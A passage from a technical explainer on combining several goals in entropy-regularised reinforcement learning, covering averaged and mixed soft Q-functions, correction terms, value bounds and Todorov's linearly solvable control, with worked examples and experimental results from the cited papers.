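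The error can stay finite even as the divergence grows without limit. At other temperatures, the correction is α times the quantity calculated above. As the temperature falls towards zero, α shrinks at the same rate as the divergence in the left room grows, so the overestimate approaches only 1.10. The error becomes infinite when each goal rules out the outcome that the other allows. Suppose goal 1 has a likelihood of 1 at A and 0 at C, while goal 2 has a likelihood of 0 at A and 1 at C. Both stored desirabilities for the left door are still 0.5, so the composed policy still favours that door, even though one goal or the other rules out every outcome behind it. Even one step away from an outcome, the stored values may not show that a goal rules it out.

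### Averaged Q-functions on a robot arm

Haarnoja and colleagues tested averaging Q-functions in a simulation where an arm pushed a cylinder across a table. They trained separate policies to push it to one of three horizontal positions (−1, 0 and 1) or to a vertical position of −1. They then averaged the Q-function for the vertical goal with the one for each horizontal goal, and compared the resulting policies with policies trained directly on the combined goals.

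They did this with three learning algorithms. Soft Q-learning learns the random policies described so far. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) learns one action per state, and normalised advantage functions (NAF) restricts the Q-function to be quadratic in the action. The table gives the mean final distance from the cylinder to its target.

| Target | Soft Q-learning, trained directly | Soft Q-learning, averaged | DDPG, trained directly | DDPG, averaged | NAF, trained directly | NAF, averaged |
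|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Bottom middle | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Bottom right | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Averaging matched or beat direct training in eight of the nine comparisons. The spread between runs was often nearly as large as the mean, so the small differences are not reliable. The only sign of a large loss from averaging was for NAF at the bottom right. DDPG did well even though its policies are deterministic, which suggests that the bound is a poor guide to practical performance.

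The task also suited this approach, because a policy for the horizontal position puts almost no constraint on the vertical one, so the two goals rarely conflict. The soft Q-learning policy for one line never pushed the cylinder near the point where the two target lines cross, but the combined policy still pushed it there.

Combining the Q-functions required no new experience, only some computation. With continuous actions, the agent can't list every action and compare scores, so Haarnoja and colleagues had to train another network to draw actions from the averaged Q-function. Training this network took a small fraction of the time needed to learn the combined task from scratch. When they tried to learn the combined task from the old data alone, without averaging, soft Q-learning failed to converge in a reasonable time.

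They then trained a real Sawyer robot arm with seven joints, which learned to stack one Lego block on another in about two hours and succeeded in all 20 trials. They separately trained a policy to avoid a fixed obstacle, averaged the two Q-functions, and ran all three policies ten times each with the obstacle in place. The combined policy stacked the blocks every time without a collision. The stacking policy alone hit the obstacle in every run but still stacked the blocks in three of the ten, and the avoidance policy never stacked them.

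This was an early demonstration that averaging could work on a physical robot, but it is weak evidence of how often averaging works. A policy with a true success rate of 75 per cent would succeed in ten runs out of ten about 6 per cent of the time. The experiment did not compare the averaged policy with one trained on the combined task. The avoidance policy was also rewarded for moving towards the target block, so the two goals already overlapped.

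### A pessimistic estimate from successor features

A different method uses successor features to estimate how well the agent's existing policies would do on the new reward. Successor features are the expected totals of each goal's reward under a given policy, such as how much of goal 2's reward the agent would collect while following the policy for goal 1. When the combined reward is a weighted sum of the goals' rewards, each policy's value on it is the same weighted sum of these totals.

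Generalised policy improvement then scores each action by the highest of these values. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent takes the action with the highest score, and the resulting policy is at least as good on the new task as every stored policy. Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019) proved in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* that the same guarantee holds for soft Q-functions when the agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(score/α).

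They call this method pessimistic because each score is the value of a policy the agent already has, and the best policy for the new task is at least as good. They call averaging optimistic for the reason given earlier. In the left room, each stored policy picks one outcome with high probability. But A and C have the same averaged reward, so favoring one adds a penalty of 0.368 without increasing the reward. The left door's score is ln 0.3 − 0.368, which corresponds to a desirability of 0.21. The true value is 0.30, between this and the optimistic estimate of 0.50. The pessimistic agent goes right with probability 0.66, more than the correct 0.57.

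Here pessimism leads the agent to the better door because a single step commits it to B. Pessimism does worse when a compromise takes many steps, because each action is scored as if the agent will return to one of its old policies straight afterwards. If both old policies lead away from the compromise, a step towards it gets a low score.

Hunt and colleagues designed tasks to expose this weakness. One location gives a reward of 1 for the first goal and 0 for the second, another gives 0 and 1, and a third gives 0.75 for both. With equal weights, the third location is worth 0.75 and the others 0.5 each. In an 8-by-8 grid, the first two locations were together in the bottom left corner and the third was in the top right. Both stored policies led to the bottom left. Averaging their Q-functions also made that corner look good for both goals, as with the left door, and neither method performed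 well.

The two methods also failed in opposite situations on simpler grid tasks. When one goal was on the left and the other on the right, the averaged policy didn't commit to either direction, while generalised policy improvement did well by following an existing policy. When one goal rewarded moving left and the other moving up, averaging worked well because the agent could do both at once, but generalised policy improvement didn't consistently take advantage of this.

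### Learning the correction

Hunt and colleagues also showed how to make averaging exact. For any weight w,

Q_w(s, a) = wQ₁(s, a) + (1 − w)Q₂(s, a) − C_w(s, a)

C_w(s, a) = −αγ E[log Σₐ′ π₁(a′ | s′)^w π₂(a′ | s′)^(1−w) exp(−C_w(s′, a′)/α)]

For the left door at equal weights, no choices follow A or C, so the final exponential is 1 and the correction is −ln 0.6, as before. In longer problems, the final exponential gives less weight to actions that lead to more disagreement later. If a good compromise can avoid the states where the policies disagree, those states contribute little. Haarnoja and colleagues' C\* takes the maximum here instead, which amounts to assuming that the agent can't avoid those states.

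The agent can learn C_w from the data it collected while learning the original goals. Unlike with successor features, it doesn't have to observe the rewards for all the goals at once. But the correction depends on the weight w, so Hunt and colleagues trained a network that takes w as an extra input, and they learned a separate correction for each pair of policies.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of goals. Ten goals form 45 pairs, and combining even three goals takes more than pairwise corrections, because the formula then includes the overlap of all three policies at once. Hunt and colleagues extended the theorem to any number of goals, but they say the correction becomes much harder to estimate and that generalised policy improvement may be more practical for combining many policies.

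They also tried a version that needs less computation. It learns the correction only at equal weights and multiplies it by 4w(1 − w) for other weights. This would be exact if both policies were normal distributions with the same variance and the correction didn't depend on the action. The shortcut can be close even when these assumptions are false. For the left door with w = 0.25, it gives 0.38, compared with an exact correction of 0.37.

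The tests of these methods used simulated bodies and the same arrangement of two exclusive targets and one shared target. They also included a Q-function trained directly with the weight as an input, which requires observing all the rewards during training.

| Simulated body | Averaged Q-functions | Generalised policy improvement | Averaging with learned correction | Q-function trained on all weights |
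|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | failed | failed | reached shared target | reached shared target |
| Arm with 5 controlled joints | mostly exclusive targets | mostly exclusive targets | reached shared target | reached shared target |
| Ant with 8 degrees of freedom | failed | almost always reached shared target | almost always reached shared target | did not learn a good policy |

A jumping ball with three degrees of freedom gave similar results to the ant, except that the directly trained Q-function also largely succeeded. When the ant had two separate targets and no shared one, the averaged policy left it between them, while the corrected policy did as well as generalised policy improvement. The correction that needs less computation worked almost as well as the full one except on the point mass, where it needed the pessimistic estimate as a lower limit.

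These experiments used three to five training runs each, and the agents had help with exploration. For the arm and the jumping ball, Hunt and colleagues trained an extra policy to reach the shared target and added its experience to the training data. They didn't use that policy when testing combinations, but its experience covered a region that the two original policies had little reason to visit. An agent that had learned only the original goals might not have collected enough data to estimate the correction there.

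The results also depended on temperature. When it was too low, the stored policies often found just one solution each, and all the methods behaved alike. When it was too high, the policies were too random to perform well.

### Corrections for any combination of rewards

In *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) proved that the correction is the optimal soft value function for a different task. Suppose an agent has solved one task and wants to solve another with a different reward. The new task's soft Q-function minus the old one's is the optimal soft Q-function for a third task. The reward for this third task is the new reward minus the old one, and its reference policy is the optimal policy for the old task.

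In deterministic, undiscounted problems, this amounts to the chain rule of probability. The chance of meeting both goals is the chance of meeting the first, multiplied by the chance of meeting the second given success at the first:

Z₁₂(s, a) = Z₁(s, a) × E[L₂ | s, a, then follow π₁]

For the left door, an agent following the policy for goal 1 meets goal 2 with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Multiplying by 0.5 gives the correct answer, 0.09. Adding Q-functions gives the wrong answer because it uses goal 2's chance of success under the reference policy, 0.5, instead of 0.18.

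Successor features store almost the right quantity. They record goal 2's expected reward under the policy for goal 1, which is an expected logarithm, but the formula uses the logarithm of an expectation. The expected logarithm is never larger. Here it corresponds to a likelihood of 0.12 instead of 0.18, which makes the estimate pessimistic.

The general theorem covers any bounded function f of the rewards, such as their minimum or maximum. The agent first applies f to its stored Q-functions and treats the result as a guess. It then learns a correction whose reward at each step is

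f(r₁, r₂) + γV_f(s′) − f(Q₁, Q₂)

where V_f is the soft value function calculated from the guess. This expression measures how far the guess is from satisfying the soft Bellman equation, and it is zero everywhere if the guess is right. For the averaged reward at the left door, it equals ln 0.3 − ln 0.5, which is ln 0.6 again. The correction is therefore exact for any f, but finding it means solving another reinforcement learning problem.

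That problem may be easier than the original one. Adamczyk and colleagues tested this in a small spiral maze with known transition probabilities, where one task was to reach the left wall and the other was to reach the bottom wall. When the combined reward was the maximum of the two tasks' rewards, the correction converged much faster than the combined Q-function did. But the uncorrected guess was already close to the optimum, so the test doesn't show how much time the method saves when goals conflict.

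Other results give limits on the combined value without exact corrections. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, found conditions on f under which applying it to the stored Q-functions gives a lower or an upper limit. For ordinary reinforcement learning, without a penalty, their limits include:

| Combined reward | Limit on the combined Q-value |
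|---|---|
| Maximum of the rewards | at least the maximum of the stored Q-values |
| Minimum of the rewards | at most the minimum of the stored Q-values |
| Negative of one reward | at least minus the stored Q-value |
| Sum with non-negative weights | at most the same weighted sum of stored Q-values |

The limit on the other side requires further learning, and the limits that don't can be too loose to guide a choice. If the reward in the two-door example is the minimum of the two goals' rewards, the left door is worth log 0.1, or −2.30. The minimum of its stored Q-values without a penalty is log 0.9, or −0.11. This limit is correct, but an agent that acted on it would again choose the left door over the right door's −0.92.

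Sums and averages give upper bounds without further work, but guaranteeing a minimum level of performance requires a lower bound. Generalised policy improvement provides one if successor features are available. In *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds*, Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni (2023) derived upper and lower bounds from any estimate of the Q-function, including an average of stored Q-functions. They calculate how far the estimate is from satisfying the Bellman equation for every state and action, then take the largest and smallest of these errors. Adding up the smallest error over all future steps gives the lower bound, and doing the same with the largest gives the upper bound.

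Because the errors add up over time, these limits are wide when the agent looks far ahead. With a discount factor of 0.98, errors between −0.1 and 0.1 mean the true value can lie up to 4.9 above or below the estimate obtained after one Bellman update. Without discounting, the formula gives no finite limit unless the errors are zero. In large problems the agent also can't check every state, so the experiments used the largest and smallest errors in a batch of data. They used the limits mainly to speed up learning, by clipping values outside them. On a standard test where an underpowered car must climb a hill, this made training faster and more stable over 20 random starts.

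*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) avoids combining optimal Q-functions by training a family of random policies in advance. It uses the product of two learned matrices to approximate how often each policy visits each state and action, so calculating a policy's value on a new reward takes little more than matrix multiplication. An agent can add the rewards, then search the family for a policy that suits the total, so the covariance between the goals causes no error. The result still depends on how accurate the matrices are and on whether the family contains a good policy for the combined goal.

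## Mixing likelihoods to pursue either of several goals

Sometimes an agent needs to meet only one of its goals. A delivery robot running low on power might have two charging stations nearby, and either will do. Multiplying the likelihoods would require both, so mixture composition takes a weighted average instead. If goal k has reward rₖ and weight wₖ, and the weights add up to one, the combined reward is

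r(s, a) = α log Σₖ wₖ exp(rₖ(s, a)/α)

This combined reward is a log-sum-exp over goals, whereas the soft Bellman equation has one over actions. It is at most the highest of the goals' rewards, and at least goal k's reward minus α log(1/wₖ). With two equally weighted goals at temperature α = 1, the combined reward is at most 0.69 below the higher of the two rewards, however badly the outcome does on the other goal.

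The table compares this with averaging the rewards, which takes the geometric mean of the likelihoods.

| Outcome | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Average of likelihoods | Average of rewards, as a likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The compromise, B, scores highest when we average the rewards, but not when we average the likelihoods. The arithmetic mean of the likelihoods exceeds their geometric mean whenever they differ, so mixing raises the score of outcomes that suit one goal and fail another. Mixing is only a soft version of "either goal will do", because the chance that at least one goal succeeds at A is at least 0.9, while A's average likelihood is lower.

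### Exact values from stored values

Let L₁ and L₂ again be the likelihoods of the two goals over the rest of a path. In a deterministic, undiscounted problem, the desirability of an action for the mixture is

E[w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ | s, a] = w₁Z₁(s, a) + w₂Z₂(s, a)

No covariance appears, so the agent can average its stored desirabilities and get the same result as planning from scratch. This gives ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.5 for the left door and 0.4 for the right. The left door would still be worth 0.5 if A and C satisfied the second goal equally well, or if the second goal were identical to goal 1, whereas adding Q-functions was correct for only one of these three pairs of goals.

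The policy follows from the same formula. Since π₀(a | s) Zₖ(s, a) equals Zₖ(s) πₖ(a | s), the best policy for the mixture is a blend of the policies for the separate goals:

π(a | s) = Σₖ mₖ(s) πₖ(a | s), where mₖ(s) = wₖZₖ(s) / Σⱼ wⱼZⱼ(s)

The blend weights mₖ depend on the state. Suppose the robot is in a corridor with a charging station four steps away on either side, and each station's desirability halves with every step of distance. At first the robot follows each station's policy half the time. After it has moved two steps towards one station, that station is 16 times as desirable as the other, and its policy gets 94 per cent of the blend. With fixed blend weights, the robot would keep turning back.

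### Linearly solvable control problems

Todorov (2009) proved these results in *Compositionality of optimal control laws* for linearly solvable control problems. In these problems, the agent picks the probabilities of the next states directly, rather than picking an action and having the environment set them. Without any control, the system moves from s to s′ with probability p(s′ | s), which Todorov calls the passive dynamics. The agent can substitute any other probabilities that don't make an impossible move possible, at a cost equal to the KL divergence between its choice and the passive dynamics. It also incurs a cost in each state it visits and a final cost when it reaches an end state.

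A coin toss illustrates the trade-off in Todorov (2009), *Efficient computation of optimal actions*. Heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. The coin starts out fair, but the agent can bias it at a cost equal to the KL divergence from the fair coin. Leaving it fair has an expected cost of 0.5, and forcing tails costs 0.69. The best choice is to reduce the chance of heads to 0.27, for a total expected cost of 0.38.

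With the temperature set to 1 and r(s) standing for minus the cost of a state, the desirability z(s) satisfies

z(s) = exp(r(s)) Σ p(s′ | s) z(s′)

at every state before the end, while at an end state it is the exponential of minus the final cost. This is the linear Bellman equation. It contains no maximum or logarithm, and each unknown z appears only to the first power. The best control is proportional to p(s′ | s) z(s′).

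Now take several problems with the same passive dynamics, the same state costs and the same set of end states, but different final costs fₖ. Suppose a new problem has the final cost

f = −log Σₖ wₖ exp(−fₖ)

At the end states, the new desirability is then Σₖ wₖzₖ. If each zₖ satisfies the linear equation, their weighted sum does too, so the formula holds at every earlier state. The best controller is the state-dependent blend given above. The proof requires shared state costs so that all the desirabilities satisfy the same equation and the factor exp(r(s)) cancels from the blend weights.

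Unlike the exact results for ordinary agents, this theorem covers random environments. But it requires that the controls and the noise can cause the same transitions, which Todorov calls a significant limitation because it excludes disturbances the agent can't influence. Conditioning on success made an ordinary agent over-optimistic about a coin toss, but it is correct here because the agent can bias the coin by accepting a penalty.

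The linear equation also makes the components easier to learn. Desirability is again an average over uncontrolled paths, here of exp(−total cost), so an agent can estimate it by letting the system run. The same paths can be used for every goal, because only the final cost differs. In his lecture slides, *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (2014), Todorov warns that the estimate can converge slowly, since an uncontrolled system may rarely reach low-cost states.

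### Flat targets, a disk and a two-jointed arm

Todorov's simplest example is a point moving along a line for 10 units of time, with some noise. The cost depends only on control effort and the point's final position x. Each component problem has a final cost of (d/2)(x − c)², which is lowest at a target c and rises more steeply for a larger d. Engineers can solve such problems with a formula, and the best control is proportional to the distance from the target. Since exp(−final cost) is a bell curve, the likelihood for a mixture of these problems is a sum of bell curves.

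He mixed three components with targets at −1, 0 and 1 and steepnesses of 5, 0.1 and 15. The resulting cost had several valleys, and the control was no longer proportional to distance. He then mixed seven components with targets spaced evenly from −1.5 to 1.5, all with steepness 5. The bell curves overlapped to form a flat region where every position was about equally good. The controller pushed the point into this region and then left it alone to save effort. Adding the seven costs would have given a single steep valley at 0, so the controller would have kept pushing the point towards the centre.

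Todorov studied how many components a family of goals needs, using a point that drifts around a disk containing an L-shaped obstacle and incurs a small cost for the time it takes to leave. The goal is to exit near a chosen angle. The final cost is 0 at that angle and rises to about 13 on the opposite side. He solved the problem for 200 evenly spaced exit angles on a grid with 24,520 interior states and 4,163 boundary states. He then compressed the solutions with a singular value decomposition, which finds the small set of patterns whose weighted sums reproduce a larger set with the least squared error.

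With either 70 or 40 patterns, the desirability was close to the exact solution, but its logarithm was harder to approximate. The patterns can take negative values, so their sum was sometimes negative near the boundary, and the logarithm of a negative sum is undefined. The range of final costs probably makes this worse. A cost of 13 corresponds to a likelihood of about 0.000002, so an error too small to see in a plot of desirability can be larger than the true value. The controller depends on ratios of desirabilities, so it is sensitive to these errors too.

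In a preliminary model of human reaching, Todorov mixed the controllers for two targets. The model used a simulated arm with a shoulder and an elbow, and a grid of about 20 million states. The mixed controller took the hand to one target or the other depending on where it started, and could switch targets if something knocked the hand off course. The controller would have interpolated between the targets if they had been closer together or the final costs had been less steep.

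Da Silva, Durand and Popović independently developed similar ideas for animated characters that walk, jump and dive. Todorov highlights their finding that the combined controller worked well even when its components were only approximately optimal.

### A library of tasks

*Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (Saxe, Earle and Rosman, 2016) turned the theorem into a general method for handling new tasks. The agent first solves a set of tasks that differ only in their end-state rewards. It stores each task's exponentiated end rewards as a column of a matrix Q, and its desirabilities as the matching column of a matrix Z. If the agent can find weights w such that a new task's vector of exponentiated end rewards, q, equals Qw, then the desirabilities for the new task are Zw.

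Their example is a simulated arm with two joints that has learned to reach individual points. The new task is to touch any part of a rectangle. Mixing the tasks for individual points produces this task without further learning, and can also produce tasks for a cross or a circle.

If no weights fit exactly, Saxe and colleagues choose the ones that minimise the distance between q and Qw. In practice, they find the least-squares solution and set any negative weights to zero. This method minimises errors in likelihood, so it has the same weakness as the compressed disk solutions. Fitting 0.01 where the correct likelihood is 0.001 is an error of only 0.009, but it changes the reward by 2.3 at temperature 1.

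A library with one task for each end state can represent any goal over those states, which also removes the difficulty with "both" goals. In the two-door example, the agent would store how desirable each door is for reaching A alone, B alone and C alone. These values are ½, 0 and ½ for the left door and 0, 1 and 0 for the right. To meet both goals, the agent weights the values by the products 0.09, 0.16 and 0.09 and adds the results, which gives the correct desirabilities of 0.09 for the left door and 0.16 for the right. Keeping the outcomes separate avoids the error from adding Q-functions, but the agent must store a task for every end state.

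Saxe and colleagues also stacked these libraries into a hierarchy. A higher layer sets the end-state rewards for the layer below, for instance by rewarding arrival in one room but not another, and the lower layer computes the movements. These rewards often match no single task in the lower layer's library, but the layer can still act optimally if they are a mixture of those tasks.

### Mixing learned soft Q-functions

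Linearly solvable methods had mostly needed a full table of transition probabilities in advance, which is impractical when the agent sees the world as images. Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, extended the result to soft Q-functions, which an agent can learn from experience. Their theorem requires:

- deterministic transitions;
- no discounting, and episodes that finish in a fixed set of end states;
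- the same running reward (the reward before the end) for every task, so that tasks differ only in their end-state rewards.

If the new task's end-state reward is the log-sum-exp of the old ones, its soft Q-function is the log-sum-exp of the old Q-functions, with the same weights:

Q(s, a) = α log Σₖ wₖ exp(Qₖ(s, a)/α)

The proof has the same structure as Todorov's. In a deterministic environment, where action a leads from s to s′, each stored desirability satisfies

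Zₖ(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)/α) Σ π₀(a′ | s′) Zₖ(s′, a′)

The factor exp(r/α) is the same for every task, so multiplying each task's equation by wₖ and adding the results gives an equation of the same form for the mixture. The mixture also has the right values at the end states, so it is the equation's only solution with those values. This is mathematically a small step from Todorov's theorem, because an agent that chooses among deterministic actions is choosing the probabilities of its next state. The practical gain is that a neural network can now learn each component from images.

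### The maximum as the low-temperature limit

As the temperature falls towards zero, the log-sum-exp approaches an ordinary maximum. The table uses the rewards from the two-door example with equal weights and varies only the temperature. B's reward is −0.92 at every temperature.

| Temperature | Mixed reward of A or C |
|---|---|
| Very high | −1.20 |
| 2 | −0.92 |
| 1 | −0.69 |
| 0.5 | −0.45 |
| 0.1 | −0.17 |
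| Approaching 0 | −0.11 |

At very high temperatures, the mixture behaves like the average of the rewards, and the compromise scores highest. All three outcomes tie at temperature 2, and below that the specialised outcomes score highest. Mixing therefore expresses "either goal" only if the temperature is low enough relative to the differences in reward.

Van Niekerk and colleagues took this limit to prove that, in ordinary reinforcement learning, the Q-function for "either goal" is the maximum of the stored Q-functions. This also follows directly from the fact that, when the tasks share their running rewards, the best path for "either goal" must be the best path for one of the goals.

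As the temperature α approaches zero, the weights stop affecting the Q-function, because each weight wₖ contributes only α log wₖ to the reward. They can still affect the policy at any positive temperature. Suppose goal 1 has a weight of 0.1 and goal 2 has a weight of 0.9. The mixed reward of C is then higher than that of A by only 0.22 at temperature 0.1, and by 0.022 at temperature 0.01. But the policy depends on this gap divided by the temperature, so in the left room the agent picks C nine times as often as A in both cases. At low temperatures, the weights mainly matter when the outcomes serve their respective goals equally well, because any difference in how well they do so would outweigh the weights as the temperature fell further.

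Generalised policy improvement also takes a maximum, but guarantees only that the new policy is at least as good as the old ones. Here the end-state condition makes the result optimal.

### Collecting objects in a video game

Van Niekerk and colleagues tested their results in a small video game where an agent moves around a grid with walls. Each episode places six objects at random: a square and a circle in each of blue, beige and purple. Every step gives a reward of -0.1, and collecting a correct object gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent sees only an 84-by-84-pixel image. A separate network learned each basic task. In the version published in 2019, each network trained for 1.5 million steps.

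To collect any purple or blue object, the agent took the maximum of the Q-functions for purple and blue. Without further training, it took the shortest path to the nearest suitable object. Van Niekerk and colleagues report that learning such a task directly was often difficult. The policy became extremely random with a strong entropy bonus and settled on a single kind of target with a weak one. They call this evidence anecdotal, and their plot for this task compares the agent with the two basic Q-functions, not with an agent trained on the combined task.

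They tested weights at temperature 1 by mixing the tasks for the purple circle and the beige square. They varied the weight in steps of 0.05 and counted how many of each object the agent collected, with 80 runs of 100 episodes at each setting. In another test, they mixed the Q-functions for all three colours and let the episode continue after the first object. The agent collected every object, always heading greedily for the next one, although no basic task had involved collecting more than one colour.

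As described, these tasks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions. A blue object ends an episode of the blue task but not of the purple one, so the tasks have different end states. The maximum is still correct, because stopping at the first suitable object is never worse than continuing to another. The weighted mixture at temperature 1 is only approximate, because the stored value for the purple circle includes paths that cross the beige square and continue, while in the combined task those paths would end at the square.

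### Random environments

Determinism is necessary for the result about the maximum. *Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Van Niekerk, James and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with three actions that lead to a red, purple or blue end state. One task gives a reward of 1 for purple, the other gives 1 for blue, and all other rewards are 0.

| Action | Chance of red | Chance of purple | Chance of blue | Maximum of stored values | True value for purple or blue |
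|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| c | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Action c always succeeds, but it looks worst because it isn't reliable for either colour alone. In this one-step problem, adding the chances of purple and blue would give the right answer, since an episode can't end in both.

The soft version has the same weakness. Suppose a fair coin flip determines whether A or C is behind the left door, and the agent maximises expected reward minus penalty. The left door's stored desirability is then 0.3 for each goal, so mixing the stored values gives 0.3, and the agent prefers the right door, which has a value of 0.4. But A and C both have a mixed likelihood of 0.5, so the left door is worth 0.5 whichever way the coin lands.

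If the tasks share their running rewards, these errors never make the composed Q-function higher than the true one, because the log-sum-exp is convex and applying it to averages gives at most the average of its values. Discounting also lowers the estimate, because raising desirabilities to a power below 1 before averaging them gives at most the same power of their average. An agent that mixes stored Q-functions may therefore miss an action that serves several goals, like c, but it won't expect successes that it can't achieve. Averaged Q-functions, by contrast, overestimate what the agent can achieve.

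If the agent instead conditions exactly on success, mixing stays exact in random environments, because desirability is then an expectation over both chance events and actions. But the agent would be over-optimistic about those events, as it was with a single goal.

### Mixing whole paths and mixing single steps

Requiring that tasks differ only in their end-state rewards removes an ambiguity in what "either goal" means. An agent could mix the likelihoods of whole paths, or mix the likelihoods at each step and multiply the results. The two methods give the same answer if the goals differ only at the end, but otherwise their answers can be very different.

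Take an agent that chooses red or blue at each of two steps. One goal is to choose red at each step, and the other is to choose blue at each step. A matching choice has a likelihood of 0.9 and any other choice has 0.1. With equal weights:

| Path | Red goal | Blue goal | Whole paths mixed | Single steps mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, red | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Red, blue | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
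| Blue, red | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Blue, blue | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Mixing the likelihoods of whole paths rewards the agent for choosing one goal and sticking to it. Mixing them at each step instead gives each colour a likelihood of ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5, so every path scores 0.25 and the agent has no reason to be consistent.

A designer might want to mix whole paths or single steps, depending on the task. A robot that can deliver a parcel to either of two addresses should finish a delivery it has begun, which calls for mixing whole paths. Mixing single steps is more suitable for a robot that must always stay in one of two safe zones, because it can switch between them freely.

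However, mixing whole paths requires memory. If the reference policy is uniform, the four paths have probabilities 0.41, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.41. The agent should therefore repeat its first colour, whether red or blue, with probability 0.41/0.50 = 0.82. A policy that depends only on the state can't do this if the state doesn't record the first colour.

The general formula gives exactly what the agent has to remember. Let Lₖ(past) be goal k's likelihood over the steps so far. For a new action, the mixture's desirability is

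Σₖ wₖ Lₖ(past) Zₖ(s, a)

When the goals share their running rewards, Lₖ(past) is the same for all of them and cancels out of the policy. Otherwise it affects each policy's share of the blend. After a red choice, the past likelihoods are 0.9 for the red goal and 0.1 for the blue goal, so their policies make up 90 and 10 per cent of the blend. The chance of red is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, as before.

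An agent can therefore mix whole paths without new learning even when the running rewards differ, provided it tracks the total of each goal's reward so far and the environment is deterministic and undiscounted. This amounts to adding the totals to the state and giving all the reward at the end, which restores the theorem's conditions. Without the totals, the agent's blend at the second step is still half and half, and it stays with one colour 50 per cent of the time instead of 82 per cent.

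The stored values also do not solve the problem of mixing single steps. Before the second choice, each colour goal has a desirability of 0.5, and in this symmetrical example the blend happens to give the right policy. The error again has the form of a covariance. If the goals that do well on the current step also tend to have high desirabilities afterwards, the stored mixture overestimates the value of mixing at each step. If they tend to have low desirabilities afterwards, it underestimates that value. For the path red, red, the stored mixture is 0.41 and the product of the two mixed steps is 0.25.

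### Relaxing the conditions

The correction that Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues proved for any bounded function of the rewards also applies to the log-sum-exp, even in random and discounted problems and when the running rewards differ. For the left door with the coin behind it, the log-sum-exp of the stored values is log 0.3 and the true value is log 0.5, so the agent would need to learn a correction of 0.51. When running rewards differ, the correction gives the value of mixing at each step, because it starts from a single combined reward for each state and action, but it does not supply the memory needed to mix whole paths.

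An agent that lacks the resources to learn a correction can still limit the error by using the upper and lower bounds that Adamczyk and colleagues derived for any estimate of a Q-function. If the tasks share their running rewards, the composed estimate never exceeds the result of one Bellman update, so the updated estimate is itself a lower bound on the true value. This guarantees a minimum value for the best policy, even when chance events make the mixture inexact. Only the upper bound depends on the largest error anywhere in the problem.

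## What the weights in a mixture mean

The blend weights mₖ(s), which set each goal's share of the policy in state s, are probabilities of a familiar kind. Suppose someone draws goal k with probability wₖ, and the agent follows the reference policy from s onwards without knowing which goal it is. If we learn only that it met the goal, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the goal was k:

P(goal k | success, s) = wₖ Zₖ(s) / Σⱼ wⱼ Zⱼ(s)

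This is the blend weight mₖ(s) from Todorov's formula. The designer's weight is the prior probability, and the desirability Zₖ(s) measures how achievable the goal is from s. *Compositionality of Linearly Solvable Optimal Control in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) uses the same formula for groups of agents and also treats the designer's weights, rescaled to sum to one, as probabilities.

An easy goal therefore gets more influence than the designer assigned to it. If two goals have equal weights but the reference policy is ten times as likely to meet goal 1, then goal 1 makes up 10/11, or about 91 per cent, of the blend.

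### Drawing a goal and keeping it

An agent could instead draw one goal using the designer's weights and pursue it to the end. The difficulty of the goals would then have no effect on how often it pursued each one. To compare this with a mixture, write Pₖ for the path distribution of an agent that has only goal k. In a deterministic, undiscounted problem, the mixture's path distribution is

P(path) = P₀(path) Σₖ wₖLₖ(path) / Σⱼ wⱼZⱼ(start) = Σₖ mₖ(start) Pₖ(path)

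So the mixture produces the same paths, with the same probabilities, as drawing one goal at the start with probabilities mₖ(start) and pursuing only that goal. All of the bias towards easy goals is present from the start. The blend weights change as the agent moves, but their average over the agent's possible paths stays the same.

The mixture does have a lower penalty for departing from the reference policy. In the two-door example, an agent pursuing either goal alone has a penalty of about 0.21. The mixture's penalty is 0.006, although it takes each path as often as an agent that flips a fair coin to choose its goal. An agent with a fixed goal has to favour A or C in the left room, while the mixture can leave that choice to chance.

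*Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (Kappen, 2005) describes a randomly drifting particle that has to pass through one of two narrow slits, at +1 and −1. While the slits are far off, the best control steers the particle towards the midpoint, because drift will probably carry it towards one of them anyway. The control starts to aim for one slit only when the remaining time falls below 1/ν, where ν is the noise level. A controller that ignores the noise pushes the particle to one side from the beginning. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes the same delay in a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side.

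Keeping several goals in the mixture also helps when something unexpected happens. The robot controller in *Probabilistic Framework for Constrained Manipulations and Task and Motion Planning under Uncertainty* (2020) recalculates the weights of its candidate plans as it moves, based partly on the remaining cost of each, so after a disturbance it can stay with its current plan or switch to another.

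### Adding a constant to one goal's reward

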